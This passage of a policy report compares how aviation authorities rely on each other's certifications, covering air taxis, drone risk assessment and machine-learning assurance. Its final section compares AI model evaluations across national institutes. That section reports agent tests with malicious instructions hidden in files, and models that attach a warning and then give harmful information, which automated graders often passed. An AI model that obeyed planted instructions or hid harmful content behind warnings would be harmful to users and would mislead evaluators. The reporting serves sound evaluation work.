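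The two years from Daeschler's letter ended in October 2026, and at the end of November officials were discussing extending the process. AIN's *EASA Strives to Simplify Rotary-wing Rule-making* (2026) reported that a joint programme called OneTeam aims to expand the low-risk agreements, harmonise the rules and eliminate safety emphasis items. Jorge Castillo, an FAA official, said the two authorities had had "a lapse a few years ago" but were back where they used to be.

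Small conventional aircraft are a sensible place to start. Authorities know the designs well, so a second review is unlikely to find much, and an undetected flaw would endanger a few people instead of a few hundred. The plan also has a reasonable stopping rule, because the authorities will keep reviewing manuals until they no longer find problems.

The recorded comments are about manuals. They provide little evidence of whether the other authority judged the structure or the controls correctly, because the importing authority no longer checks those. Accident and fault reports from aircraft in service could provide some of the missing evidence, as could an occasional full review of an aircraft chosen at random.

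Eliminating safety emphasis items would be a bigger step, especially for airliners, because importing authorities would lose their main way of choosing which subjects to examine. Little is lost if OneTeam removes an item by agreeing on a single rule and interpretation. But if the list disappears while the disagreements remain, the importing authority will depend even more on what the exporting authority thinks is worth mentioning.

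### Audits of national authorities by ICAO and the United States

An authority can also judge a whole foreign system from audits by others. ICAO has run its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme for 25 years. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* explains that auditors look for eight "critical elements" of a working system, including aviation laws, qualified staff, and procedures for certification, continuing surveillance and the resolution of safety problems. The auditors work through standard questions in eight areas, such as airworthiness. If a state cannot show enough evidence on a question, ICAO records a finding and lowers the state's score.

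The average score in the audits of 2022 to 2024 was 68.67%. States scored lowest on resolving safety issues, at 57.14%, followed by surveillance and qualified staff, both at about 63%. These elements matter most to a country relying on another country's certificate, because they concern what an authority does after it has written its rules. ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* lets anyone look up a state's scores by technical area.

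Scores can change quickly. Logistafrica's *Nigeria* reports that the country's score rose from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% in April 2026, after ICAO verified that it had fixed problems found earlier. That is an achievement, but it mainly shows that Nigeria now has arrangements it lacked before. The score does not measure how well Nigeria's engineers would judge an unfamiliar flight control system.

The FAA has audited foreign authorities itself since 1992, under its International Aviation Safety Assessment programme. It checks whether the authorities of countries whose airlines fly to the United States, or want to, oversee those airlines to ICAO's standards. It rates each country Category 1 (pass) or Category 2 (fail). Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing US flights but cannot add new ones, and US airlines cannot use their own flight numbers to sell seats on those airlines'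 flights. Mexico was in Category 2 from 2021 to 2023.

The ICAO audit is broader and more detailed than the American one and covers more countries, but a country's airlines do not automatically lose routes after a low score. A failing grade in the American programme harms a country's airlines, so its government has a strong reason to fix the problems. However, one country makes the judgement, and its own airlines compete on the same routes. Both programmes assess the aviation authority, not individual aircraft designs. Neither replaces the FAA's assessment of another authority's technical skill, which it makes before agreeing to rely on that authority's design approvals.

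### Competence, diligence and candour

An authority that relies on another needs to know whether the other is competent to judge a design, was diligent with this particular one, and is candid about its doubts and mistakes. No single measure covers all three.

| Measure | Competence | Diligence | Candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours, times and new issues | Little evidence | Shows the importing authority's effort, but not the first authority's | None |
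| Technical validation | Good evidence on the parts examined | Good evidence on the parts examined | Some, if the engineers compare the design with what they were told |
| Desktop audit | Shows whether staff apply the agreed criteria correctly | Shows whether the files are complete | Some, if the auditor chooses the files |
| Observing internal quality audits | Some evidence | Shows whether the authority finds and corrects its own lapses | Good evidence, because outsiders see its weaknesses |
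| ICAO audit | Shows whether it has laws, procedures and trained staff | Shows its general habits of surveillance | Little, because the state supplies much of the evidence |
| US assessment | The same, mainly for overseeing airlines | The same, mainly for overseeing airlines | Little, because a failing grade is costly |

The 737 MAX shows why these qualities have to be judged separately. The FAA was widely regarded as competent, but it had not been diligent about MCAS. More candour would not have helped much, because the FAA did not have the relevant information to share.

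Candour is the hardest to measure, but one possible indicator is how often a certificating authority uses its discretion to classify a modification as Non-Basic. An authority that does this invites another to look for mistakes in its work, at some cost to a company in its own country. The authorities already count Non-Basic projects, so they would only have to record the reason for each classification.

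## Pilotless aircraft and machine learning: recognition without a settled standard

The FAA and EASA have reduced repeated checks most for small aircraft of familiar kinds. Pilotless air taxis, long-range drones and software that learns from data are at the other extreme. An authority reviewing one of these from abroad may have no rule of its own to compare with the foreign one, or only a rule that nobody has yet applied to a finished aircraft.

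### When two standards are equivalent

A foreign standard is equivalent to a domestic one if every design that meets it is at least as safe as the domestic standard requires. This is a broader claim than a finding of equivalent safety, which covers a single design.

Comparing two codes rule by rule works for conventional aircraft because engineers on both sides have decades of practice with the rules and know what evidence each authority accepts. New rules lack this history, and authorities tend to write them as broad objectives. What they require in practice then depends largely on the tests an authority accepts as proof and the conditions in which it lets the aircraft fly, so two authorities could adopt the same wording and still approve aircraft that differ greatly in safety.

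### Chinese, European and American requirements for air taxis

An electric air taxi takes off and lands vertically, usually on several battery-powered rotors. Neither the aeroplane code nor the helicopter code fits it well, so each authority had to write new requirements. EASA published a special condition for the whole class in 2019 and revised it in 2024 after working with the FAA to bring their requirements closer. The FAA began with criteria for individual designs, including those of the American companies Joby and Archer, and published general guidance in July 2025. The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) wrote requirements for a single aircraft, the two-seat EH216-S made by the Guangzhou company EHang.

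| | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Special conditions for one design (2022) | One special condition for the class (2019, revised 2024) | Criteria for single designs, then general guidance (2025) |
| Largest aircraft covered | Under 650 kg, two seats | 5,700 kg, nine passengers | About 5,670 kg, six passengers |
| Pilot | None on board, but a crew on the ground | On board, under the EU's 2024 operating rules | On board in the Joby and Archer designs |

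CAAC explained its approach in *Special Conditions for EHang EH216-S Unmanned Aircraft System* (2022), a paper that China presented to ICAO's assembly. China told the other members that no airworthiness standard in the world applied to pilotless passenger aircraft, and offered its conditions as a reference for countries writing their own.

Much of the text of the Chinese conditions resembles EASA's special condition. Both require, in almost the same words, that each catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single failure. EASA has also published numerical limits for "extremely improbable". In an air taxi with paying passengers, each type of catastrophic failure may occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. For the smallest aircraft in private use, the limit is once in ten million, so the phrase covers a hundredfold range within one authority's rules. The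 Chinese conditions give no figures and leave the methods of showing compliance to CAAC's approval. CAAC may have agreed strict figures with EHang, but a foreign engineer can't tell from the conditions.

Other requirements deal with the lack of a pilot on board. The flight control system must work without the data link to the ground, and the aircraft must follow set emergency procedures if the link fails. The ground crew must be able to communicate with the passengers. The aircraft must detect and avoid terrain, obstacles, bad weather and other unmanned aircraft. The English version does not mention crewed aircraft here, which may be a translation error. If the original omits them too, that might be tolerable on a fixed sightseeing route but would be a concern in a country where helicopters fly low over cities. The European and American texts assume a pilot on board, so they contain few comparable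 requirements.

### What China approved

EHang applied for a type certificate in December 2020. CAAC accepted the application in January 2021 and issued the special conditions in February 2022. According to EHang's *Airworthiness Certification Process*, the company finished its compliance tests in August 2023, and CAAC issued the type certificate that October.

CAAC wrote the requirements after it had the design. This is normal for a special condition, and probably unavoidable for the first aircraft of its kind, but it weakens the requirements as an independent test. Under the US–EU procedures, one new special condition is enough to trigger technical validation, and special conditions make up the core of this aircraft's certification basis.

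EHang and its partners have since obtained production, airworthiness and operating certificates, so the aircraft now has all four approvals that Chinese rules require. The operating certificate covers sightseeing, not a general air taxi service. BusinessAviation.aero reports that it permits flights at a park in the city of Hefei, in daylight and normal weather, along pre-approved routes over sparsely populated areas and outside controlled airspace.

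EHang still could not sell tickets to the public in August 2026. *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引* (吴, 2026), in China's *National Business Daily*, reports that the final approval in Hefei was delayed after a serious accident in late June. The accident involved a piloted light aircraft with no direct connection to EHang, but regulators became more cautious about the whole sector. Caixin's *监管收紧致载人业务前景不明 亿航撤回6亿元年营收指引* (2026) also describes slower approvals across low-altitude aviation since the accident. EHang withdrew its revenue forecast for the year.

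### The EH216-S abroad

The delay at home gave EHang a reason to look abroad. In August 2026 it launched a "Global Fast Track Program", which aims to take a country from evaluating the aircraft to introducing it in as little as four months. *China's EHang Is 'Fast Tracking' Autonomous Air Taxis Globally* (Daleo, 2026) reports that partner countries would validate an aircraft China has already approved instead of evaluating it from scratch. The United States had not yet certified any electric air taxi, with or without a pilot.

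No other country appears to have given China's type certificate legal effect by issuing its own certificate. Several have instead allowed particular flights:

- Brazil's ANAC granted an experimental flight authorisation, as a company release on 50skyshades announced. Authorities issue such permits for designs they have not approved.
- In Qatar, EHang flew between the port of Doha and the Katara district under an operational authorisation from the national authority. EHang describes an eight-minute flight that replaces a 30-minute drive.
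- In Abu Dhabi, EHang carried a passenger on a demonstration flight, which FLYING Magazine's *EHang Completes Middle East’s First Passenger-Carrying eVTOL Demo Flight* calls the first outside China.
- Sri Lanka, the first member of the fast-track programme, approved the aircraft for testing in November 2026. The aviation minister and his deputy were the first passengers, according to Xinhua's *Sri Lanka licenses Chinese manufacturer to test pilotless air taxi service* (2026).

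Thailand has gone further than most. Its Civil Aviation Authority (CAAT) runs a regulatory sandbox, which lets a company operate under supervision and within set limits before full rules exist. When the sandbox opened in October 2025, EHang said it was "months—not years" from commercial service, according to ASDNews' *EHang Launches AAM Sandbox Initiative in Thailand* (2025). Ten months later it was still hoping for a Thai operating certificate by the end of 2026. In March 2026 CAAT witnessed a memorandum on air taxis between EHang and three other companies (CAAT, 2026), but this was not a regulatory approval. EHang is now taking the sandbox model to Vietnam, during what Aviation Week's *EHang Exports Sandbox Model To Vietnam Amid China Delay* calls an "indefinite regulatory stall at home".

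China's certificates may well have made these authorities more willing to allow flights. But a permit for a test or a demonstration depends mostly on the authority controlling where the aircraft flies, in what weather and over whom. It requires much less confidence in CAAC's findings than a certificate that would let any local airline buy the aircraft. In Qatar, EHang also flew from one point to another in a city, which China's operating certificate did not cover, so Qatar's authority had no Chinese judgement about that kind of flight to rely on.

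The flight record cannot replace the missing findings either. Xinhua's *Ride the Future｜Passengers share* (2026) counts nearly 100,000 flights in 23 countries, and EHang reports no accidents among them. Even if all 100,000 were comparable, a clean record would show with 95% confidence only that the accident rate is below about 3 in 100,000 flights. At ten minutes a flight, that limit is one accident in roughly 5,600 hours, far above one in a billion.

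International law is another obstacle, because Article 8 of the Chicago Convention forbids an aircraft to fly without a pilot over another member state unless that state specially authorises it. The C919 can fly to Mongolia on its Chinese certificate of airworthiness, but the pilotless EH216-S would need Mongolia's permission to cross the border.

### The five-country roadmap and the US–EU commitments

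In June 2025 the FAA and the authorities of the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published a roadmap for certifying new types of aircraft, such as electric air taxis. They are trying to align their rules before many of these aircraft reach the market. They plan to develop common requirements step by step, share what they learn from early projects and use their existing bilateral agreements to shorten validation.

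The roadmap creates no joint certificate and does not oblige any of the five authorities to accept another's certificates. Its main advantage is its timing, because differing rules become harder to change once authorities have certified aircraft under them and manufacturers have paid to comply. The five share similar legal traditions and have long experience of each other's work, so success among them would be weak evidence that China could join.

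EASA is not part of this group, but it made separate commitments with the FAA at their June 2026 conference. AVweb reports that the two agreed to harmonise their approval pathways for advanced aviation technologies and to base more of their rulemaking on operational data. Senior leaders will review progress regularly, and the next conference is in Cologne in June 2027. These commitments concern process and leave open questions such as how the FAA would treat an air taxi that EASA had certified to its own numerical targets.

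### The Specific Operations Risk Assessment

Many authorities have agreed on a method for judging drone risk without agreeing on which drones are safe. The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of experts from the aviation authorities of more than 60 countries, wrote the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). It covers flights too risky for simple general rules but which do not require full certification of the aircraft. The operator carries out the assessment and the authority reviews it.

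Suppose a company wants to inspect power lines with a drone 2.5 metres across that flies at up to 30 metres per second. It would fly beyond the pilot's sight, below 500 feet in uncontrolled airspace, over countryside with fewer than 500 people per square kilometre. SORA 2.5, the current version of the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, has ten steps.

1. The operator describes the operation, including the drone, the route, the crew and the emergency procedures.
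2. A table gives the ground risk class from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. The example scores 5.
3. The operator can lower the score with measures that protect people on the ground. A well-tested parachute brings it down to 4.
4. The operator finds the air risk class, from *a* (hardly any chance of meeting a crewed aircraft) to *d* (busy airspace near a large airport). Low flight over countryside is *b*.
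5. The operator may argue for a lower air risk class, for example by flying where or when other traffic is rare. The company in the example does not.
6. The air risk class determines how well the drone or its crew must detect and avoid other aircraft in flight. For class *b* the requirement is low.
7. A second table combines the ground and air scores into an overall assurance level from I to VI. A ground score of 4 and an air class of *b* give level III.
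8. The operator works out how reliably the drone must stay inside its planned area, which depends on what lies next to it. A nearby stadium would call for stronger safeguards.
9. The assurance level determines which safety objectives apply, such as crew training, maintenance and the reliability of the data link, and how strong the evidence must be. At the weakest setting the operator may simply declare that it complies, and at the strongest an independent party has to check.
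10. The operator puts the evidence into a single file, and the authority decides whether to authorise the operation.

Small changes in the inputs can greatly change the requirements. Without the parachute, the company's drone would keep its ground score of 5 and reach level IV. In the EU, EASA then has to verify the drone's design, and at levels V and VI the drone needs a type certificate. An authority that accepted weaker evidence for parachutes, or used an older population map, could put the same flight in a different level. SORA makes such disagreements easy to find, because another authority can see from the file which step produced the difference.

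JARUS has no power to make law, so SORA entered national rules through authorities that gave its text legal effect. The EU's 2019 drone regulation requires a risk assessment for operations in the middle risk category, and EASA adopted SORA that year as an accepted way to carry it out. EASA moved to version 2.5 in 2025, and the UK introduced its own edition that April. Canada and Australia also use the method for complex flights.

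Within the EU, the common method supports a limited form of recognition. An operator with an authorisation from one member state can apply to fly in another by sending a copy of the authorisation, the planned locations and any changes to the operator's safety measures. The second state checks only whether the measures suit the local ground and airspace, and confirms if they do. This division of work is sensible because the first authority can better judge the operator and the second knows its own towns and flight paths.

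### The American route

The United States belongs to JARUS but did not build its rules on SORA. Its existing rules, Part 107, require most commercial operators to get an individual waiver before flying beyond the pilot's sight, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. The FAA wants to replace many of these waivers with standing requirements in a new Part 108.

The proposed rule covers drones that weigh up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) with their payload and fly no higher than 400 feet (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*). The limits on an operation depend partly on how many people live below. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet industry standards the FAA has accepted, and the FAA would not issue type certificates. Only drones made in the United States or in countries with a suitable bilateral agreement would be eligible, extending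 the older system of agreements to a new field.

SORA can handle unusual flights that rule-writers did not foresee, but every operator has to produce an assessment and every authority needs staff who can judge it. Fixed categories are faster to apply once they exist, but the FAA has found them slow to write.

Congress wanted a proposed Part 108 rule by September 2024, but the FAA did not publish one until 7 August 2025. President Trump ordered a final rule by 1 February 2026, and the FAA missed that date too (DroneXL, 2026). *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reports that on 10 July the FAA sent its final text to the White House office that reviews regulations. The FAA also missed Congress's 7 December deadline for publishing the final rule, and the text was still under review the next morning, according to *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*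 (Ryan, 2026).

The main dispute is over right of way. The proposal would require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to yield to drones in some circumstances. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists exceptions near airports, in busier controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts. In January 2026 the FAA reopened the comment period on these provisions.

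The outcome will affect how foreign authorities treat American approvals. If American rules let drones operate on the assumption that aircraft not broadcasting their position will give way, manufacturers have less reason to fit sensors that can detect those aircraft. The same drone could then be acceptable in Kansas but unsafe in France, and a French authority would have to examine the basis for the American approval to discover the assumption.

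### Why conventional software assurance fits machine learning poorly

Aircraft software has had a shared method for decades. Manufacturers follow a standard called DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe. The American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE wrote it together, and both the FAA and EASA accept it as a way to show compliance.

Engineers break down what the aircraft needs the software to do into increasingly detailed requirements, until each is specific enough to write as code. Every line of code must trace back to a requirement, and every requirement must lead to code that fulfils it (Sherifi, 2024, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace*). The engineers then write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. Code that no test reaches may be doing something nobody asked for,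 or may reveal a missing requirement.

A neural network breaks this chain. Its code is short and generic, mostly multiplying inputs by numbers called weights and adding up the results. Training adjusts the weights automatically using data, and the weights determine the network's behaviour. An engineer cannot trace the network's ability to recognise a runway in rain to a particular weight. Measuring code coverage does not help much either, because a single image may run nearly all the code, giving an almost perfect score without showing how the network will handle the next image.

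Testing alone cannot show that a system meets the highest levels of safety. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) gives the target for a critical function such as flight control as at most one failure in a billion hours. To demonstrate this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Ordinary software couldn't pass such a test either, but authorities trust it because developers follow a disciplined process from requirements to code.

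That path has limits too. Levy and Perl report that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software developed under the standard. This is impressive, but the original MCAS largely did what its designers had specified, and the specification was unsafe. Traceability shows that software matches its requirements, but not whether the requirements are right.

Mathematicians can sometimes prove properties of a neural network directly, but such proofs need access to the weights and, according to Levy and Perl, become impractical beyond a few thousand neurons.

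### What EASA and the joint industry standard ask for

EASA's guidance replaces the missing trace with evidence about data and training, which it calls learning assurance. The applicant must define the operating conditions in which the system has to work and show that the training data represent them. The applicant must also estimate how well the network will perform on unseen data and show that its outputs stay stable across all the operating conditions, including rare ones. Conventional development follows a V, down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA adds a second V for data, training and checks on the trained model, which makes a W.

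EASA's guidance sorts machine learning systems by how much they decide. At Level 1 the system assists a person, at Level 2 it can act while a person oversees it and can override it, and at Level 3 it has more autonomy, up to decisions that nobody can override. EASA published its first guidance for Level 1 in 2021 and later extended it to Level 2. *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation industry* (Barr and Imroz, 2025) reports that guidance for Level 3, which a pilotless aircraft flown by a learned system would need, is planned for 2028. The EH216-S is not a test case for this part of the regulatory system, because its special conditions contain no section on machine learning.

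Engineers at the German Aerospace Center worked through a case that comes close to meeting EASA's objectives. A new collision-avoidance system chooses its advice from a table so large that even a much reduced version takes up more than 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has about 512 megabytes of memory. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, trained small networks to reproduce simplified versions of such a table. The best designs got at least 97% of the entries right. The engineers then checked the network against every entry and stored the ones it got wrong in a small backup table. The system looks in the backup table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there, so its answer is correct at every point in the original table.

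The method is convincing because the original table is a complete specification, so the engineers could check every answer. But it guarantees nothing between the points of the table, where real aircraft will often be. No complete table exists for a network that finds runways in camera images. Christensen and colleagues note that earlier work found learned systems compatible with conventional assurance for some less critical functions, such as classifying runway signs, but that the most critical functions need new methods.

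The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Its first edition focuses on systems that finish learning before they enter service. Under it, developers set requirements for the learned component, manage the data as carefully as code, and verify the trained model. They then verify the model again on the aircraft's computer, because converting it to run there can change its behaviour. Ordinary software around the model stays under existing standards.

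The standard was in development in 2024, and Christensen and colleagues, who call it AS6983, still described it as "forthcoming" in August 2026. The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024, and EASA opened a consultation in November 2025 on turning its guidance into formal specifications. A manufacturer that wants to certify a learned system in late 2026 therefore has to agree on much of the method with its own authority for each project. An importing authority would then have to judge both the system and the method.

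### Whether shared methods spread more easily than certificates

The record so far suggests that authorities adopt shared methods more readily than they accept each other's certificates. EASA adopted SORA within about two years of its first edition, and other authorities followed without a treaty. Three years after China certified the EH216-S, no other authority appears to have validated the certificate, despite the manufacturer's efforts. The reason is probably that an authority gives up little independence by adopting a method. It still makes every decision itself, whereas an authority that recognises a Chinese type certificate relies on the judgement of engineers it may never have worked with.

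The comparison is not entirely fair, because an inspection drone endangers far fewer people than an air taxi with passengers, and one Chinese aircraft is a small sample. DO-178C is a better test because it applies to the most critical software on airliners, and it too spread widely. It has also made certificates easier to recognise, since an FAA engineer finds the same objectives and kinds of evidence in a European software file as in an American one.

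But authorities can choose not to adopt a method, as the American drone rule shows, and a common method doesn't guarantee common results. Two authorities can apply SORA to the same flight and disagree about the parachute. A shared method can also spread a mistake, as the harmonised rules on changed products did with the 737 MAX. No common method exists yet for critical machine learning. Authorities that want to recognise each other's approvals of learned systems would do better to finish the joint standard first and compare a few real projects under it. Until then, the importing authority will have to examine the method behind each certificate from the beginning.

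## Whether two countries' evaluations of an AI model can be compared

Governments have also begun to share methods for testing AI models. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of public institutes. China is not a member. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

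Whether one country can use another's test result depends on what it needs the result to show. A measurement is repeatable if another tester with the same model, questions and settings gets the same result, within a stated margin of error. Two measurements are comparable if any difference between them is due to the models rather than the testers. A finding of safety is a judgement that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Two laboratories may find that identical wings break at the same load, but neither can call the wings safe without a rule about how strong a wing must be.

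### What a model evaluation consists of

Suppose a government wants to know whether a model can break into computer systems. Its testers give the model practice problems, each of which hides a piece of text that the model can reach only by exploiting a weakness. Before they start, the testers have to make the choices below. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, discusses most of them.

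| Choice | What the testers decide | How it can move the result |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which release to test, and whose servers run it | Some hosts compress a model to save computing power, which can make it less capable |
| Safeguards | Whether the developer's protections against misuse are on | A capable model that refuses a task looks as if it cannot do it |
| Prompts | The wording of the instructions, and any worked examples | A prompt that suits one model may confuse another |
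| Tools | Whether the model can run code or search the web | A model may fail without a tool, or find the answers online |
| Effort | How long the model may reason, and how many attempts it gets | More effort usually raises the score, up to a point |
| Scoring | Who or what grades the answers, and how to combine attempts | A lenient grader passes answers that a strict one fails |

The last two choices can produce very different scores from identical answers. If a model solves a problem on 30% of its attempts, testers who average ten attempts will report 30%. Testers who give full credit if any of the ten succeeds will report the problem as solved about 97% of the time. The average describes ordinary use, and the higher figure describes what an attacker who keeps trying could achieve.

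A tester who repeats an evaluation without changing anything may still get slightly different answers. Testers can turn off the deliberate randomness in a model's output, but some variation remains, for example because of how servers group requests together.

### November 2024: three testers, one model

The network's first joint exercise was the closest it has come to having several countries repeat the same test. The US, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the scores, in percent, on school mathematics problems and on a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. (AISI stands for AI Safety Institute in Singapore's case and now for AI Security Institute in Britain's.)

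| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 96.2 (89.9 before correction) | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| Reading | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

In mathematics, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and let it reason step by step, but Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one. The institutes shared their code and the model's answers, and traced the gap to how their software picked the final answer out of the model's working and how long they let the working run. After the correction, Singapore and the United States were 0.2 points apart. The British score remained 1.6 points below the American one, which is more than the stated margins explain.

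The members got approximately the same results on an easy public test, but only after debugging the test together. If Singapore had tested the model alone, it might well have published 89.9, and nobody abroad would have had an obvious reason to doubt that figure.

The reading scores differ because the institutes deliberately prompted the model differently. The US team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two teams gave basic instructions. All three scores are legitimate, since one government may want to know how a model performs with little help and another may want to know the best it can do. But if two countries tested two different models this way, they could mistake a gap of almost ten points caused by prompting for a difference between the models.

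The US institute also ran a knowledge test in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, and the members made language the subject of their next exercise.

### February 2025: human and automated graders

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, in which the members tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Singapore ran the tests in every language. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests, on slightly different computing set-ups.

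A third model graded each answer as acceptable or not, and then people who knew the language did too. By the human grades, the two tested models gave acceptable answers 85.1% and 73.7% of the time on average. Both generally did somewhat better in English.

The automated grader's results differed from the human graders' on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). Most often, the tested model had given a warning followed by harmful information, and the automated grader had accepted the answer because of the warning.

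Japan's institute published a fuller breakdown for 400 answers from each model, which shows how misleading an overall agreement rate can be.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on which people and the automated grader agreed about acceptability | 90% | 95% |
| Answers that people found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of those, answers that the automated grader caught | 41 | 11 |
| Unacceptable share by human grading | 20% | 7.5% |
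| Unacceptable share by automated grading | 10% | 2.8% |

The automated grader raised no false alarms, but it missed more than half of the unacceptable answers. If one government used human graders and another used the automated grader, they could give Model 1 the same prompts, receive the same answers and report failure rates of 20% and 10%. No single correction factor would fix this, because the human graders' rate was about twice the automated rate for Model 1 and almost three times for Model 2. Both methods rated the same model as worse. The real disagreement may be larger, since Japan's graders could see the automated grades while they worked.

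Human graders also disagreed with one another. French and English graders read similar answers about disabling copyright protection and differed on whether the details were specific enough to help an offender. Another prompt concerned the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's grader pointed out that it had expired there in 2016, so the prompt made no sense under Canadian law. Many languages had only one or two graders, and Korea's reported that the same person sometimes changed their mind on a second reading.

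In the test, one model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English, and some Telugu answers were so garbled that graders marked them harmless. A government that saw only the scores could conclude that a model was safe in Telugu when it could barely write the language.

The UK led a separate cybersecurity part of the exercise. It tested Mistral Large on 40 hacking tasks in English and Korean and on 13,000 prompts from a French test, running each task and prompt ten times. This time the members agreed on prompts and software beforehand, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this saved time afterwards.

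### July 2025: agents, tools and settings

The third exercise tested agents, models that can plan and use tools to carry out a task. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two parts of the exercise.

The part that Singapore led tested two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and banking. Some tasks asked for help with fraud. Others were harmless requests, but had a malicious instruction hidden in a file or could lead a careless agent to leak private information. An agent passed if it handled the task safely, for example by refusing it, ignoring the hidden instruction or asking for clarification. Model A passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and Model B between 14% and 35%.

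Model A passed 46% of tasks on average, and with 156 tasks, a pass rate near that has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Model A's average lead of 23 points over Model B is too large to be chance, but many of the differences between languages are small enough to be. Chapters can also report different figures for the same result. Model A's pass rate in English is 57% in Canada's chapter and 60% in France's. One possible reason is that France left out ungradable tasks and Canada counted them, which would make France's figure higher.

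Two automated graders did worse here than the single one had in February. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that their average disagreement with human graders was about 23% and 28%, and Seah and colleagues found the most disagreement in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The automated graders were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than the human graders.

Canada's team also noticed that agents working in Farsi often started a harmful task but failed to finish it because they could not use the translated tools. The team expects such models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. An agent's safety score from another country may therefore go out of date when the developer improves the model, even if the model attempts harmful tasks just as often.

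The UK led the part on hacking. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). They used two open models, E and F, and two public problem sets, InterCode and Cybench. All three testers started from the same settings, then changed one setting at a time.

| Change | Effect on the share of problems solved |
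|---|---|
| Harder problems (Cybench instead of InterCode) | The largest effect: Model E fell from about 68% to 11%, and Model F from 57% to 8% |
| Double the text the model may process per attempt, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (word fragments) | Almost none |
| Different instructions | Drops of up to about 6 points on InterCode, but no significant effect overall |
| No Python tool, or no command-line tool | Small drops, because the models usually found a way round |
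| More randomness in the output | Model E's average score on InterCode fell by 39%; Model F changed little |
| Ten attempts per problem instead of five | Little further gain in certainty |

Prompts and tools had smaller effects than the November exercise might suggest. But the models were fairly weak, and UK AISI warns that more capable ones may make better use of extra effort. If so, testers who copied the 2025 limit could understate what a current model can do.

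The tests also had faults. One problem told the model to open a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", and the mistake caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A search of the records found signs of similar faults, such as missing files and broken internet access, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Another country that ran the same software would reproduce these failures, so repeating the test would confirm the result only if the test was sound. Similarly, Europe would not have exposed MCAS by using the American approach to changed products.

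People can also introduce mistakes when they summarise results. Seah and colleagues show in their analysis that Model E was sensitive to randomness, but they name Model F in their list of key findings, and UK AISI repeated the mistake in its summary. An official who read only the summary would take extra care with the wrong model.

### Who ran the tests

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, recorded what each member did in the three exercises. Singapore and the UK led parts of all three and ran models in each. Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of them. In the third exercise, Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. The United States did not take part in that exercise. Adan and colleagues found no later joint exercise published by October 2026.

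The reports may leave out some of the smaller contributors' work, and Adan and colleagues cannot tell whether Canada and Kenya chose their roles. Still, the division of labour limits what the exercises can show. In the language tests, one institute usually produced the main results and others graded them, so the members learned far more about differences between graders than about differences between testers. The exercises can compare two models tested side by side under a shared set-up, as when Model A beat Model B in every language, but they have not shown that a score from one country's own test is comparable with a score from another's.

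### What the 2026 best-practice document settles

In February 2026 the members set out points of consensus, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises. One is that evaluations should be transparent and "in principle, repeatable". The United States took part, and NIST, the US standards agency, announced the results in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The best-practice document followed in July, when the network met in Seoul.

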